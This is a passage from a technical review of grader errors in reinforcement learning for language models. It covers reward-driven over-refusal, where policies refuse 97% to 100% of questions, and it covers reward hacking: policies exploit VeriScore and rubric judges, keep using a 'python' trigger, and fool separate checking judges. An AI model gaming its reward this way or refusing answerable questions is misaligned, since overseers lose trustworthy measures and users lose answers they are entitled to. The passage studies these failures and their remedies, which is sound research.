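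Under KnowRL's reward, a policy can earn more by refusing than by answering. A correct answer earns 2, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the policy is right with probability p, attempting an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average. That is more than a refusal earns only if p is above two thirds, so a policy that would be right 60% of the time does better by refusing. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the policy ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions. In the fifth, which used a lower learning rate and began with a round of supervised training, it refused only 0.2%, so whether the policy learned to refuse depended on the training setup as well as the reward.

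Supervised training on short answers cut the average length of FAITH's biographies from 274 words to 3. The later reinforcement learning left the length unchanged.

These results reflect the small scale of the training runs more than what the rewards can achieve. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, training only a small set of added parameters. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and its average reward barely rose. For most methods, the model after supervised training was already about as good as the final one, so the rewards had changed little.

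Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported much larger gains from the full training run. The share of supported claims rose from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies and from 60.2% to 79.7% on another set of questions. But VeriScore both supplied the reward and measured the result, as the politeness classifier did. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model learning what VeriScore wrongly accepts. A human audit of claims from before and after training would show how much.

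### Rewards from rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, such as "tells the patient to stop taking the drug". An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total credit for those criteria. Rubrics allow training on questions that have no short reference answer, but the judge can be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion, and the rubric can leave out something important.

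Gupta and Joshi describe a study that measured both problems, using a panel of stronger models as the standard. On medical rubrics, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that an answer did not meet. As training went on, the share of the policy's newly earned credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65%. By the end, most of the apparent progress was therefore undeserved, even though the judge had seemed fairly accurate on a fixed set of answers.

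With a strong judge, this share did not rise. But when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of the prompts. Those judges could also be wrong, but the result suggests that the policy had learned to satisfy the rubric while getting worse on qualities the rubric left out. A more accurate judge can't correct that, because it applies the same incomplete rubric.

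### Which remedy for which error?

**Rechecking rejections** can correct false rejections. TinyV, a small model from Xu and colleagues, rechecks only the answers that the rule checker rejected. Using it raised the policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. TinyV can't catch false acceptances, and it adds new ones whenever it overturns a correct rejection. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often this happens.

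**Correcting the gradient** addresses random errors, and Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do it. One, the backward correction, replaces each reward r with (r − FPR) / J, where J is the grader's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, an accepted answer earns 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5, so correct answers earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. But when J is small, the corrected rewards become extreme. With a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4, they are 6 and −4, and a few chance errors by the grader can dominate an update.

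The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate, FNR. It gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of FNR − 1, here 0.1 and −0.9. The weights average 0 for correct answers and −0.6 for wrong ones, so training pushes down wrong answers and leaves correct ones alone. Either correction has to come after the usual step of subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, because that step cancels any change that only replaces 1 and 0 with two other numbers.

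Cai and colleagues estimated the false-rejection rate during training by using TinyV to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule checker | LLM judge | Rule checker and rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
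| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction did best for every model, scoring about 1.4 to 2.4 points above the rule checker. Rechecks without the correction did worse than the rule checker for three of the four models, which conflicts with Xu and colleagues' result. TinyV's false acceptances may be part of the reason. Replacing the rule checker with an LLM judge gave worse results in every case and left the Llama model below its starting point.

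Corrections can also help when errors depend on the answer's format. In another test, the grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction and rose to 31.9% with the forward correction. But Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed when the reference answers were wrong, even with the true error rates. The remedy in that case is to check the references. Nobody has tested either correction against exploitable errors, and there is little reason to expect them to work, since a single rate can't describe an error that the policy learns to produce more often.

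Stronger graders can address exploitable errors, but accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how much they will help. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on such a test but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. It works better to train a judge on the inputs that fool it. In one experiment, this reduced average false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and eliminated the collapses they had caused. A new search still found inputs that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so the developer would have to repeat the process.

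A trusted but expensive grader can also replace the usual one on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader once every ten steps, and runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. They had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct answers.

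**Tracking an independent grader** can reveal all of these problems in time to stop training, though it doesn't correct any errors. The developer regularly grades a sample of the policy's new outputs with a grader that plays no part in the reward. In the example with the always-accepted style, the average reward rises from 0.46 to 0.99, while an independent measure of accuracy would peak and then fall. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such a trusted score next to the training reward. They also advise measuring the grader's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

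A second LLM judge may not be independent enough of the first to catch its errors. In one surveyed study, policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the separate judge used to check the policies. In another, the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their combined votes gave only about as much information as two independent votes. People should therefore label at least part of the sample, including outputs that both graders accept.
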